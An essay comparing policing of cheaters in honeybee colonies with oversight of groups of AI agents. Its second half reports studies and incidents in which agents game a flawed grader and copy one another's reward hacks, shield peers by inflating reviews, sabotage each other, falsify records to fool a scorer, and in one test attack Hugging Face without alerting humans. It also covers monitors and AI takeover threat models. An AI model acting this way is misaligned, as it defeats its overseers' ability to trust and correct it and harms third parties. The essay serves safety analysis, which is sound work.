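The Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, lives in the far south of South Africa. Its workers can't mate, but their unfertilised eggs develop into females, a process called thelytoky. This happens in more than 99% of eggs laid by Cape workers but in less than 1% of unfertilised eggs in other honeybees, according to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* (2016). As an egg forms, meiosis produces nuclei with one set of chromosomes each, and two of these nuclei fuse to restore the usual two sets. The daughter is a clone of her mother apart from small differences caused by crossing over.

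Cloning greatly increases the reward for cheating. An ordinary worker that replaces a brother with a son raises her relatedness to that offspring from 0.25 to 0.5, whereas a Cape worker that replaces one of the queen's daughters with a clone of herself raises it from about 0.3 to almost 1.

Cloning also removes the relatedness argument for policing, for both the workers and the queen. The queen's relatedness is 0.5 to both her own daughters and her workers' clones. Earlier experiments showed that Cape workers can still police, but not all colonies do. Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002), in *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)*, moved worker-laid and queen-laid eggs into three colonies and found one that did not police.

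A clone that becomes an ordinary worker may never reproduce, so a worker gains most when her clone becomes a queen. Oldroyd calls such a worker "genetically reincarnated" in the University of Sydney's *Virgin birth has scientists buzzing* (2020).

Jordan, Allsopp and colleagues (2007), in *Cheating honeybee workers produce royal offspring*, measured how often workers' offspring are raised as queens. They swapped queens or brood between colonies so that each queen was unrelated to the workers around her and her offspring could be told from theirs. Of 39 developing queens in seven colonies, 23 were workers' offspring. The colony's own workers had laid eight of these, and workers from other colonies had laid 15. Only 0.8% of the brood in ordinary worker cells came from workers, so the workers from other colonies seem to have targeted queen cells.

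The experiment shows that Cape workers can replace a queen's daughters on a large scale, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often they do, because two of the colonies supplied 21 of the 23 worker-laid queens.

### How a takeover proceeds

Cape workers do the most damage in colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*. A Cape worker is unrelated to the brood there, so she gains nothing by helping to rear it.

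Neumann and Hepburn (2002), in *Behavioural basis for social parasitism of Cape honeybees (Apis mellifera capensis)*, describe the steps of a takeover, beginning with how the parasite reaches a new colony. Honeybees often enter a neighbouring hive by mistake, but Cape workers also seem to seek out more distant ones. Researchers marked 12,034 workers from Cape, *scutellata* and hybrid colonies and, ten days later, found 579 in other colonies at the same site and 89 at other sites. Cape workers were the most likely to travel between sites, and more than 80% of those that did came from a single colony.

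Guard bees inspect arrivals at the entrance, but *Parasitic Cape honey bee workers*, by Beekman, Wossler and colleagues, reports that *scutellata* guards gave parasitic Cape workers no special treatment.

Once inside a host colony, the parasites start to reproduce. Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, found that they can do so because they activate their ovaries while the host queen is still present and lay eggs that host workers fail to remove. The parasites also imitate several of the queen's glandular secretions, and the hosts treat them as "false queens".

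The parasites may not need a perfect imitation, because they could protect their eggs partly by laying them where policing is weak. In one experiment, *scutellata* workers in the upper boxes of a hive, away from their queen, removed worker-laid and queen-laid eggs at similar rates. The host queen also has some defence. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* (2018) reports that queens can suppress parasitic workers by changing what the workers' mandibular glands secrete.

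Host workers feed the parasites' larvae better than their own. The new parasites do little foraging or brood care, so the colony has fewer working bees as their numbers grow. Foraging declines first, and then the hosts and parasites fight at the entrance and inside the hive. Later the host queen disappears, though Neumann and Hepburn could not say how or why. The colony dies after about nine weeks on average, and the surviving parasites can move to another colony.

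### The spread of one lineage

In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape colonies north into *scutellata* territory, where their workers took over an estimated 30,000 *scutellata* colonies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (2019) estimates the losses since then at thousands of colonies a year and the affected area at about 275,000 square kilometres, which is larger than the United Kingdom.

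All the parasites in this area descend from one worker. Apart from a few mutations, researchers found no more than two versions of each DNA marker they tested, the maximum a single bee can carry. The lineage has long outlived its founder, like the contagious tumour of Tasmanian devils.

The clonal lineage's uniformity may also be a weakness. When researchers introduced parasites into *scutellata* colonies for a second time, the hosts rejected more than 90% of those from the clonal lineage within 24 hours, much faster than they rejected the other bees tested. Hosts may find it easier to learn the scent of parasites that all smell alike. This defence has not ended the losses, perhaps because many colonies do not survive their first infestation.

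### Genes for cloning and genes for parasitism

Geneticists have disagreed about what allows Cape workers to clone themselves. Aumer, Stolle and Allsopp (2019), in *A single SNP turns a social honey bee (Apis mellifera) worker into a selfish parasite*, attributed it to a change in one letter of DNA in a region that does not recombine. They suggested that harmful gene variants in this system keep the trait from becoming established easily in other subspecies.

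In 2020, Yagound and colleagues crossed Cape and *scutellata* bees, crossed the hybrids back to Cape bees, and looked for DNA that cloned offspring consistently shared. In 49 females, only markers around the gene *GB45239*, on chromosome 11, fitted this pattern. The researchers found the variants in every Cape genome they examined but not in honeybees elsewhere, as the University of Sydney's *Sex and the single bee* also reports.

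The gene probably helps to separate chromosomes, and it is less active in the ovaries of bees that clone themselves. That makes it a convincing candidate, since cloning depends on an abnormal meiosis. The evidence so far is correlational, and altering the gene in living bees would be a stronger test.

To be a successful parasite, a worker needs active ovaries and queen-like secretions as well as the ability to clone herself. If every Cape bee carries the variants for cloning, those variants cannot explain why one worker's descendants replaced all the other parasites in the north. The 2016 genome study linked several parts of the genome to parasitism. *Attack of the dark clones* (2021) extended the search to the genes behind other reproductive traits and body colour in the two subspecies.

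### Leaving the police or killing the queen

Some workers escape policing by laying eggs in colonies where policing has stopped. Workers of the Asian honeybees *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana* enter unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and lay eggs there, according to Ratnieks and Wenseleers. By contrast, *Drones Do Not Drift between Nests in a Wild Population* notes that workers produce less than 1% of male brood in normal *A. cerana* colonies.

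*Rebel honeybee workers have a tendency to become intraspecific reproductive parasites* (2018) describes a similar tendency in western honeybees, whose unusually fertile workers, known as rebels, tend to reproduce in other colonies. They have many opportunities to do so in apiaries, where up to 40% of a colony's workers may come from other hives.

Dwarf queens of the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata* evade control as larvae by becoming queens in cells meant for workers, but as adults they are far less likely than normal queens to head a colony.

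Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their queen. This removes an important enforcer but does not end policing, because workers also eat each other's eggs.

Killing the queen also ends the supply of new sisters. A bumblebee worker's relatedness is 0.75 to a sister but only 0.5 to her own son, so she would lose by killing a queen that was still producing the next generation of queens. She has much less to lose late in the season, when the queen has switched to laying male eggs. Workers' sons generally appear only after this switch.

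### What keeps the parasites in check

Anarchic workers damage the colony that rears their own relatives, which limits how far anarchy can spread. Parasites mostly damage unrelated colonies, so their main limit is the supply of hosts. The Asian honeybee parasites have to find a queenless colony before it dies out. Cape workers can exploit healthy colonies, but they kill their hosts and then have to find new ones.

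Suppose 100 colonies are infested and each infests an average of 0.8 others before it dies. After ten rounds of about nine weeks each, 11 colonies are infested. If each infests 1.2 others instead, the number rises to 619. A small change in how easily parasites reach new hives can therefore determine whether an outbreak dies out.

A parasite that kills its host quickly has less time to reach the next one. Neumann and Hepburn report that the clonal lineage seems to kill colonies faster than parasitic workers from Port Elizabeth, in the Cape bee's native range, do, but that it spreads less efficiently. Its workers tend to stay on the combs and are less likely to leave the hive.

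Beekeepers can offset this by moving infested hives and keeping colonies close together. Beekeeping did not create the behaviour, since parasitic workers also travel by themselves and workers reproduce successfully in the Cape bee's native range. But Neumann and Hepburn say that moving many Cape colonies north increased takeovers by orders of magnitude.

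## What biological policing suggests for populations of AI agents

A group of AI agents, like a honeybee colony, can contain members that exploit the others' work. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and often exchanging messages with other agents. Agents in a group may also share stored work, so each can build on what the others have produced. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that exchanges between agents could come to outnumber those involving people. A few agents in a group may be misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what the people in charge intended.

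Essayists have compared misaligned AI to cancer, and some researchers have compared safeguards to an immune system. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) draws lessons from how the body restrains immune cells that attack healthy tissue, but notes that such analogies have limits. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) proposes defences that protect an agent's values while it is running, to complement the training that gave it those values. These arguments rest on analogy and don't show that AI agents behave like cells.

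Biological policing suggests four precautions: removing the reward for cheating before trying to catch cheaters, making sure reports of cheating lead to consequences, combining restraint inside each agent with outside checks that fail independently, and planning for false alarms. Experiments on AI agents partly support the first two. The case for independent checks rests mostly on analogy and arithmetic, and the case for planning for false alarms rests mostly on analogy and a few indirect measurements.

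### One hundred agents and a flawed grader

In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers studying how AI agents collaborate saw cheating spread through the group. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that they gave 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple problems to ones nobody had proved, to 100 agents all running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read every proof that the automatic grader had accepted. The researchers instructed them not to cheat and warned that any agent caught bypassing the grader would get no credit.

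In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 of the problems honestly. Then one agent discovered a flaw in the grader that let it pass off worthless proofs as solutions. The system added these proofs to the library, where other agents found them and copied the method. Over the next 27 minutes, the group "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

The researchers classed 9% of the agents as exploiters, which ignored the ban and used the flaw, and 5% as converts, which hesitated before using it. Another 24% were whistleblowers, which refused to cheat and protested. The remaining 62% never noticed and kept working on genuine proofs while the unsolved problems disappeared.

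The task's rules rewarded cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the first agent to submit an accepted proof closed that problem to all the others. An honest agent could therefore work hard on a proof and lose the problem to a false one that took far less effort. The warning against cheating also lost its force once agents saw cheats enter the library without penalty, and one agent concluded that it was a bluff.

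One whistleblower examined the library, worked out that the proofs were false and told three other agents. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others boycotted the task or demanded that the organisers strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the problems. Several of them, and some of the converts, suggested ways to fix the grader.

None of this stopped the cheating. The agents sent their complaints through a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run. They also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it.

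The same pattern appeared in independent runs, so it was not due to chance. But a case study cannot show which feature of the set-up mattered most, or whether the cheating would have stopped if someone had read the complaints. Cutting off communication would probably not have been a good remedy, because the whistleblowers discovered the fraud through the same library that spread it.

### Removing the reward

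Fair meiosis gives every gene an equal chance of being passed on, which removes the reward for competing harder. Honeybee nurses underfeed larvae in worker cells, so they don't have to kill surplus queens later. In the DeepMind study, the equivalent would have been keeping each problem open and withholding credit until a stricter check confirmed the proof.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested part of this idea in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

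When one sentence in the instructions told agents working alone that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had no examples to copy. In a comparison group without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

Seeing other agents cheat successfully had an even larger effect. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheater had been penalized. This reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

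Withdrawing approval therefore helps, but two-thirds of the agents still copied a cheat that had visibly failed. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents whose record never marked any work as accepted. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Cheats may spread without approval because they show other agents a method that passes the test. Vaid also suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. Acceptance in these experiments was only a label and brought no further benefit, so the experiments may have measured the effect of permission rather than reward. The DeepMind agents competed for something they could lose, but there was no comparison group.

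Removing the reward for cheating completely may also be hard. The DeepMind researchers argue that repairing flaws one at a time can't keep up with agents that search for new ones quickly and persistently. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, which would at least make flaws in the visible tests less useful.

### Giving reports consequences

When a honeybee worker finds another worker's egg, she eats it, detecting the cheating and removing its product in a single act. The DeepMind whistleblowers could detect false proofs but could not remove them.

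In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents could reduce cheating if they came early enough. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. A warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced the number to 18. In a larger team with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Once the system had accepted the cheat, however, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% after the same warning when the cheat had no label. The warning's position also mattered, since a note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference.

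Detection alone did not stop the cheating either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it cheated. Vaid did not test what happens when the system deletes a rejected cheat, which would be closer to what insect workers do when they eat another worker's egg.

These experiments are good evidence that early warnings reduce cheating and that reversing an acceptance reduces it further. They do not show that reports would have saved the DeepMind group, where cheats had already been accepted by the time most whistleblowers discovered them.

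### Whether agents report each other

A system that depends on reports also needs agents that report cheating. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, placed 1,260 agents in 420 teams of three and gave them coding tasks with a faulty test. In a third of the teams, a scripted fourth member said that it had cheated and that everyone did. Agents running two Claude models mentioned this cheating in 87–97% of their final reports, while agents running five other models mentioned it in at most 20%.

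Part of this gap arose because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the scripted message, so they had nothing to report. Agents running the other four models usually read it, but most of them also cheated, whereas the Claude agents never cheated. Egg-laying bumblebee workers gain by eating each other's eggs, but an agent that has cheated gains nothing by reporting a teammate for the same thing.

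Telling agents that a human auditor reviewed the team chat did not reliably make them report more cheating. About 31% mentioned the cheating when they expected an auditor and 29% when they did not. A teammate's good example had a clearer effect. Overall, 63% of agents cheated when the scripted teammate was silent, and 56% cheated when it said it had left the faulty test unsolved and had explained why. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models whose behaviour varied most, the share fell from 78% to 45%.

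Some agents may even protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study of seven models by researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz. Its results suggest that an AI agent supervising others may inflate its assessments if it thinks a bad review could get them shut down. But Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) notes that critics attribute the results partly to the experiment's setup. If the effect is real, severe penalties could make honest reports rarer, which is a reason to start with mild penalties. The DeepMind researchers also recommend graduated sanctions, though their reason is that they see the library as a shared resource that needs rules to protect it.

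### Whether agents can punish free-riders

Economists study punishment with public goods games, in which each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pool that benefits everyone. In some versions, players can then pay to fine those who contributed little. People contribute about 12 more tokens in the final round when they can punish each other, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). When AI agents played, the option to punish lowered final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

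*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a version of the public goods game in which agents chose each round between a group that allowed fines and one that did not. An agent had to spend its own tokens to fine another agent, so it could save tokens by leaving punishment to others, as in Frank's model of ostracism. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, became free-riders. Copying an institution that works for people is therefore not enough to make AI agents cooperate.

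Refusing to deal with a cheater is a milder sanction than a fine. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulated 100 farms, each run by an AI agent with a short list of written principles. Half the farms grew barley and half grew hops, and a farm had to trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each agent then decided how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in taking over other farms. Generous farms spread more slowly, and the agents revised their principles after every round, so generosity tended to disappear.

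Chassang compared three sets of starting principles, with these average results over 100 rounds:

| Starting principles | Trades completed | Total beer | Beer sent to humans | Share sent to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send humans at least half | 99% | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Also refuse partners that don't share with humans | 92% | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
| Also refuse partners that don't enforce these rules | 76% | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |

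Refusing to trade with selfish partners helped humans. The strictest principles raised the share sent to humans further, but they prevented so many trades that humans got only slightly more beer. Under all three, the share had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds.

A simplified version of the model helps to explain the decline. Suppose that selfish farms make up a fraction u of the population, and that the rest are enforcers, which send humans a share s of their beer and trade only with each other. An enforcer meets another enforcer with probability 1 − u and keeps 1 − s of the beer. A selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms but keeps everything. Enforcers spread only if

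(1 − s)(1 − u) > u

which means that u must be less than (1 − s)/(2 − s). If enforcers give away half their beer, they start to lose once selfish farms exceed a third of the population. Random changes in the agents' principles can eventually carry the population past that point. Going back is harder, because enforcers would then have to grow from a small minority to more than two-thirds.

Chassang therefore proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, which share with humans and exclude others, but do so only when they form a large enough majority. In a simulation, they kept the share sent to humans higher, and for longer, than agents following the other principles did. This matches El Mouden and colleagues' finding that policing is easier to maintain than to establish. However, humans get nothing from pragmatic enforcers when there are too few of them.

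### Combining inside restraint with outside checks

A body's defences against cancer inside and outside its cells work best together when they fail independently. AI agents can have both kinds. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, which is strong restraint inside the agent. The AI reviewer was an effective outside check, rejecting 171 of 172 cheats.

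An agent that shows restraint when tested alone may cheat in a group. The model that cheated in 94% of cases after seeing an accepted cheat cheated in only 7% when working alone. Some amoeba strains also build normal fruiting bodies alone but cheat when mixed with other strains. Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that collusion and conformity often arise in groups of agents, and that safeguards inside individual agents cannot prevent them. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, draws the same lesson from real incidents.

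Outside checks could make up for much of this weakness. If 34% of agents cheat, as they did in the reviewer experiment, and a reviewer misses one cheat in 172, only about one submission in 500 would be a cheat that the reviewer accepts. The reviewer ran the same model as the agents it checked, so a model can detect an obvious cheat that it often commits itself. Both the agent and the reviewer might fail to detect a subtler cheat, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

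The two defences can also fail together for other reasons. A supervising agent that protects its peers would be least reliable when those peers most needed supervision. An agent that has lost its restraint may attack the system that checks it, much as losing p53 can weaken the immune response to a tumour. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, then looked for ways to manipulate the system that scored them.

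None of these studies measured how often an agent's restraint and an outside check fail at the same time. Data support each defence, but the advice to make them independent comes from biology and from multiplying their probabilities of failure.

### Budgeting for false alarms

An immune system that attacks more cancer cells also attacks more healthy cells, which are far more numerous. Misaligned agents would also be a minority. Suppose 10 agents in 1,000 are misaligned, and a check flags 90% of them and 2% of the others. It flags 9 misaligned agents and about 20 aligned ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged agents are aligned.

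To detect cheats, Vaid used an automatic detector to flag suspicious code and AI readers to examine everything it flagged. In the first experiment, only 78% of the flagged submissions were cheats. After Vaid revised the detector, the figure was at least 99.4% in the next six experiments. A check can therefore become very accurate against one familiar kind of cheating, but this is little evidence that it will be accurate against new kinds.

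False alarms could do more damage if agents can punish each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three agents running the same model each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although all three were following their instructions. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own.

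The outcome depended on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each one, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. The experiment shows that agents can mistake a conflict of instructions for sabotage and retaliate, but it is only indirect evidence about false accusations because the agents were defending their own work rather than policing cheaters.

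Making agents less suspicious would create the opposite problem. Anthropic also tested whether an agent could make good decisions when one of its four sources lied, and whether groups of four could reach the right answer when only individual members knew the decisive facts. Greater scepticism helps against the liar but makes it easier to dismiss the one member with the decisive fact. A similar trade-off arises when the body removes T cells in the thymus. Yet Mythos 5 was about 85% accurate on both tests, so better judgement can improve both at once.

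Biology also suggests making mistakes easy to correct. A honeybee colony can replace a lost egg more easily than a body can replace a lost organ. For AI agents, this might mean moving suspicious work out of the shared library until someone has checked it. Other agents could not copy a cheat in the meantime, and honest work would only be delayed. But if two flags in three are false, the checker would spend most of their time on honest agents.

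## Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Policing in bodies and insect colonies mostly deals with cheaters that arise one at a time among cooperative neighbours. Many AI agents, by contrast, may run the same model and share its faults. They can also influence each other through messages, and they work for people outside the group. These differences make policing harder in some ways and easier in others.

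### Copies that fail together

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of defecting, meaning cheating or working against the people in charge. If they defect independently, the formula for cancer risk in a body with many cells applies, and the chance of at least one defector is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Perfect copies in identical situations would all do the same thing, so the chance of any defection would be only 0.1%, but all 1,000 agents would defect at once, including those assigned to police the others.

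| Group of 1,000 agents | At least one defects | At least ten defect | All defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 63% | 0.00001% | Practically 0 |
| Ten independent models, 100 perfect copies of each | 1% | 1% | Practically 0 |
| Perfect copies of one model | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Each row has an average of one defector. A group of independent agents often includes a defector, but honest agents almost always far outnumber it, as other workers do a single egg-laying worker in a honeybee colony. Policing by other members is useless if every agent defects.

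Real agents fall between these extremes. Copies of one model receive different instructions and messages, and their output is partly random. The 100 agents in the DeepMind study all ran the same model, yet some cheated while others protested.

The cells of a body are also copies, but a new mutation normally damages one cell and leaves the same gene working in its neighbours. A fault in a model's training is more like an inherited mutation, such as the damaged p53 gene in every cell of a person with Li-Fraumeni syndrome.

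Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues for variety more generally, noting that farmers plant several kinds of seed so that one disease cannot destroy a whole field. But ten models are about ten times as likely as one to produce some defectors, and they may not be independent if their developers trained them on similar data.

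Uniformity can also make cheaters easier to police. Honeybee colonies that have already met the clonal Cape parasites quickly reject most of them. Similarly, developers who find a fault in one copy of a model know what to look for in all the others.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills that each was meant to complete alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and almost all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

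Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how that program worked. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined the attack.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

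The high participation rate does not show that most agents joined because others had. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were looking for information about the scorer and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Anderson says agents probably discovered the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Agents running the same model on the same kind of impossible task could have done much of this without any peer pressure.

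The board still mattered, because agents learned about the attack there and found the means to join it. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the behaviour came from shared faults and how much spread from agent to agent. The conditions were also unusual. According to Anderson, OpenAI had switched off its monitoring systems for the test and used models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks.

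The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them for the investigation, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Identical models and shared interests

Two agents that run the same model have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. If that made them clones with a relatedness of 1, Hamilton's rule would favour any sacrifice that helps another copy more than it harms the agent making it.

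Hamilton's rule measures benefits and costs in offspring, and an AI agent normally has none. A company does not make more copies of a model because one copy helped another. Boudry makes a similar point about deception in *What Does AI Want?*. A gene that causes deception becomes more common if the deception succeeds, whereas a deployed model's spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

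Even so, some of the OpenAI agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information, a sacrifice like that of the amoebae that die to form a stalk. Many of these agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Anderson reports that OpenAI also blames training in which agents work under another agent, which may have taught them to defer to other agents' requests.

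Shared weights do not guarantee cooperation either. In an Anthropic experiment, copies of the same model that were given conflicting instructions sabotaged each other's work. Designers can't count on identical agents to protect a common interest, or on unrelated agents to refuse to collude.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Kinship could become more relevant if agents that help their copies are copied more often themselves. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI because selection requires only variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. Companies already modify, copy and replace their models, which satisfies all three conditions.

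Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents with weaker constraints. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so a company using the first agent might outcompete one using the second. Kin selection would not help people, because AIs would favour one another over humans.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that people choose which AI systems to keep, much as breeders choose which animals to breed. Breeding can make animals docile, so competition between AI systems need not make them selfish. Developers also copy improvements from unrelated models, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens the comparison with natural selection. But Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

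*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment selects. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) responds that regulators cannot use this distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

The comparison with breeding is convincing for today's commercial models, whose developers decide what to train and release. But developers can select only against behaviour they detect. Anderson argues that removing rogue groups of agents will leave the most persistent and hardest to find. T cells have the same effect on tumours, because they kill the cells they recognise and leave those that evade them.

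### Spreading by message

A suppressor gene normally spreads from parents to offspring. Defences took dozens of generations to appear in laboratory flies invaded by the P element, and hundreds in the great eggfly butterfly.

Agents can copy behaviour from a message within minutes. Within three hours of the first message on the OpenAI agents' main board, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. If the number of agents using a cheat doubles every ten minutes, it grows from one to more than 1,000 in 100 minutes, so an overseer who reads the records the next morning will be much too late to stop the spread.

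Hendrycks also expects AI generations to pass far faster than biological ones, perhaps several within minutes. Boudry and Friederich point out that bacteria also pass genes to one another, not only to their offspring, so this kind of spread is not unique to AI. The contagious tumour of Tasmanian devils also spreads from animal to animal. These are differences of degree, but if the difference in speed is large enough, a defence can come too late.

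Defences can also spread quickly, because a developer can design a correction and install it in every copy of a model at once. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI can inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. That could speed up both cheating and enforcement, so the outcome depends a lot on which starts first.

### Planning around the overseers

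A tumour that escapes the immune system has no plan and no idea of what the immune system will do next.

The OpenAI agents did try to predict their overseer. They read a research paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check their records for forbidden methods. They then worked out how to falsify parts of those records. Investigators found false entries in about 7% of the records they examined, and all of these entries were small, obvious tests. The agents often tried to get around automatic checks, but they rarely showed any intention of hiding from humans.

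A check that catches 99% of cheating in an ordinary trial could perform much worse against AI agents that study it. Suppose the check misses 1% of all possible ways to cheat. A cell that changes at random has a 1% chance of finding a method the check misses, but an agent that can work out where the gap is can use it every time and tell other agents about it.

Foresight also lets agents respond to deterrence at once, whereas restraint among honeybee workers takes many generations to evolve. But deterrence can backfire. The OpenAI agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already obtained by cheating. They didn't, because they expected the scorer to make a check that it did not make. Instead, they turned to more elaborate cheats, including the attack on Hugging Face.

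People can also divide wrongdoing among agents so that checks on individual agents miss it. Anderson describes a hacking group that got past Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 by splitting a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless and giving them to separate copies of Claude. An overseer who examined any one of these agents might have found nothing wrong, whereas a T cell can find a sign of cancer in a single cell.

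### Whose interest the police serve

Honeybee workers and suppressor genes police others for their own genetic benefit. Policing among AI agents needs to serve someone outside the group, the person or organisation the agents work for. Biological policing gives no reason to expect that it will. For example, when mosquitoes evolve resistance to an engineered gene drive, the resistance protects them from the drive and works against its designers' aims.

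If most agents in a group are misaligned, they could likewise police the honest ones. The OpenAI agents developed rules for their message board, including ways to claim a job, order others to wait and veto a plan. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, an agent introduced signed messages to prove who had sent them. Within about an hour, others were checking the signatures. Agents also pressured reluctant volunteers to go through with experiments they had agreed to. These rules worked only some of the time, but they mostly served a group that was trying to cheat.

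The board's rules did prevent at least one further offence. An agent asked the others whether it could email a stranger from a compromised account, another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. The outcome was good, but the agents had treated each other as the authority on what was allowed. Another agent that found an exposed security key asked the board to contain the problem and did not tell a human.

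Making each agent obedient to humans may not be enough to prevent this. Anderson cites research showing that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each member accepts it individually. Human control over the group therefore needs its own safeguards, such as the power to stop all the agents and a way for any of them to report directly to people. Some of the OpenAI agents that considered raising the alarm saw no way to do so, and others thought it was not their job.

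### Learning from failures

Biologists study the defences that survived evolution's trial and error, in which countless bodies, colonies and populations failed. In the laboratory, cheaters drove whole populations of *Myxococcus* bacteria extinct. Other bacteria survived, but humanity has no spare societies to replace one that fails.

If each serious AI incident had a 5% chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of such harm occurring at least once in 20 incidents would be 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%. If 20 separate populations of bacteria each had a 5% chance of dying out, the most likely outcome would be that 19 survive.

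For this reason, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026). Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle neglects the benefits of new technology, and blames it for avoidable deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power. But he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves.

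Boudry also takes some comfort from biology, where parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. This is weak reassurance, because species that parasites did wipe out are no longer around to study, and parasitic Cape honeybees routinely destroy the colonies they invade.

Developers can test AI on a small scale before release, which should make many failures survivable, but the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

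### What designers can do

Unlike natural selection, designers can inspect agents, test them under controlled conditions, retrain them, return to an earlier version and deliberately vary the models they use. Biologists have to infer why a worker bee eats an egg, but the investigators could read what the OpenAI agents wrote as they reasoned. This written reasoning may not fully explain an agent's behaviour, but it provides far more information than the protein fragments to which T cells respond.

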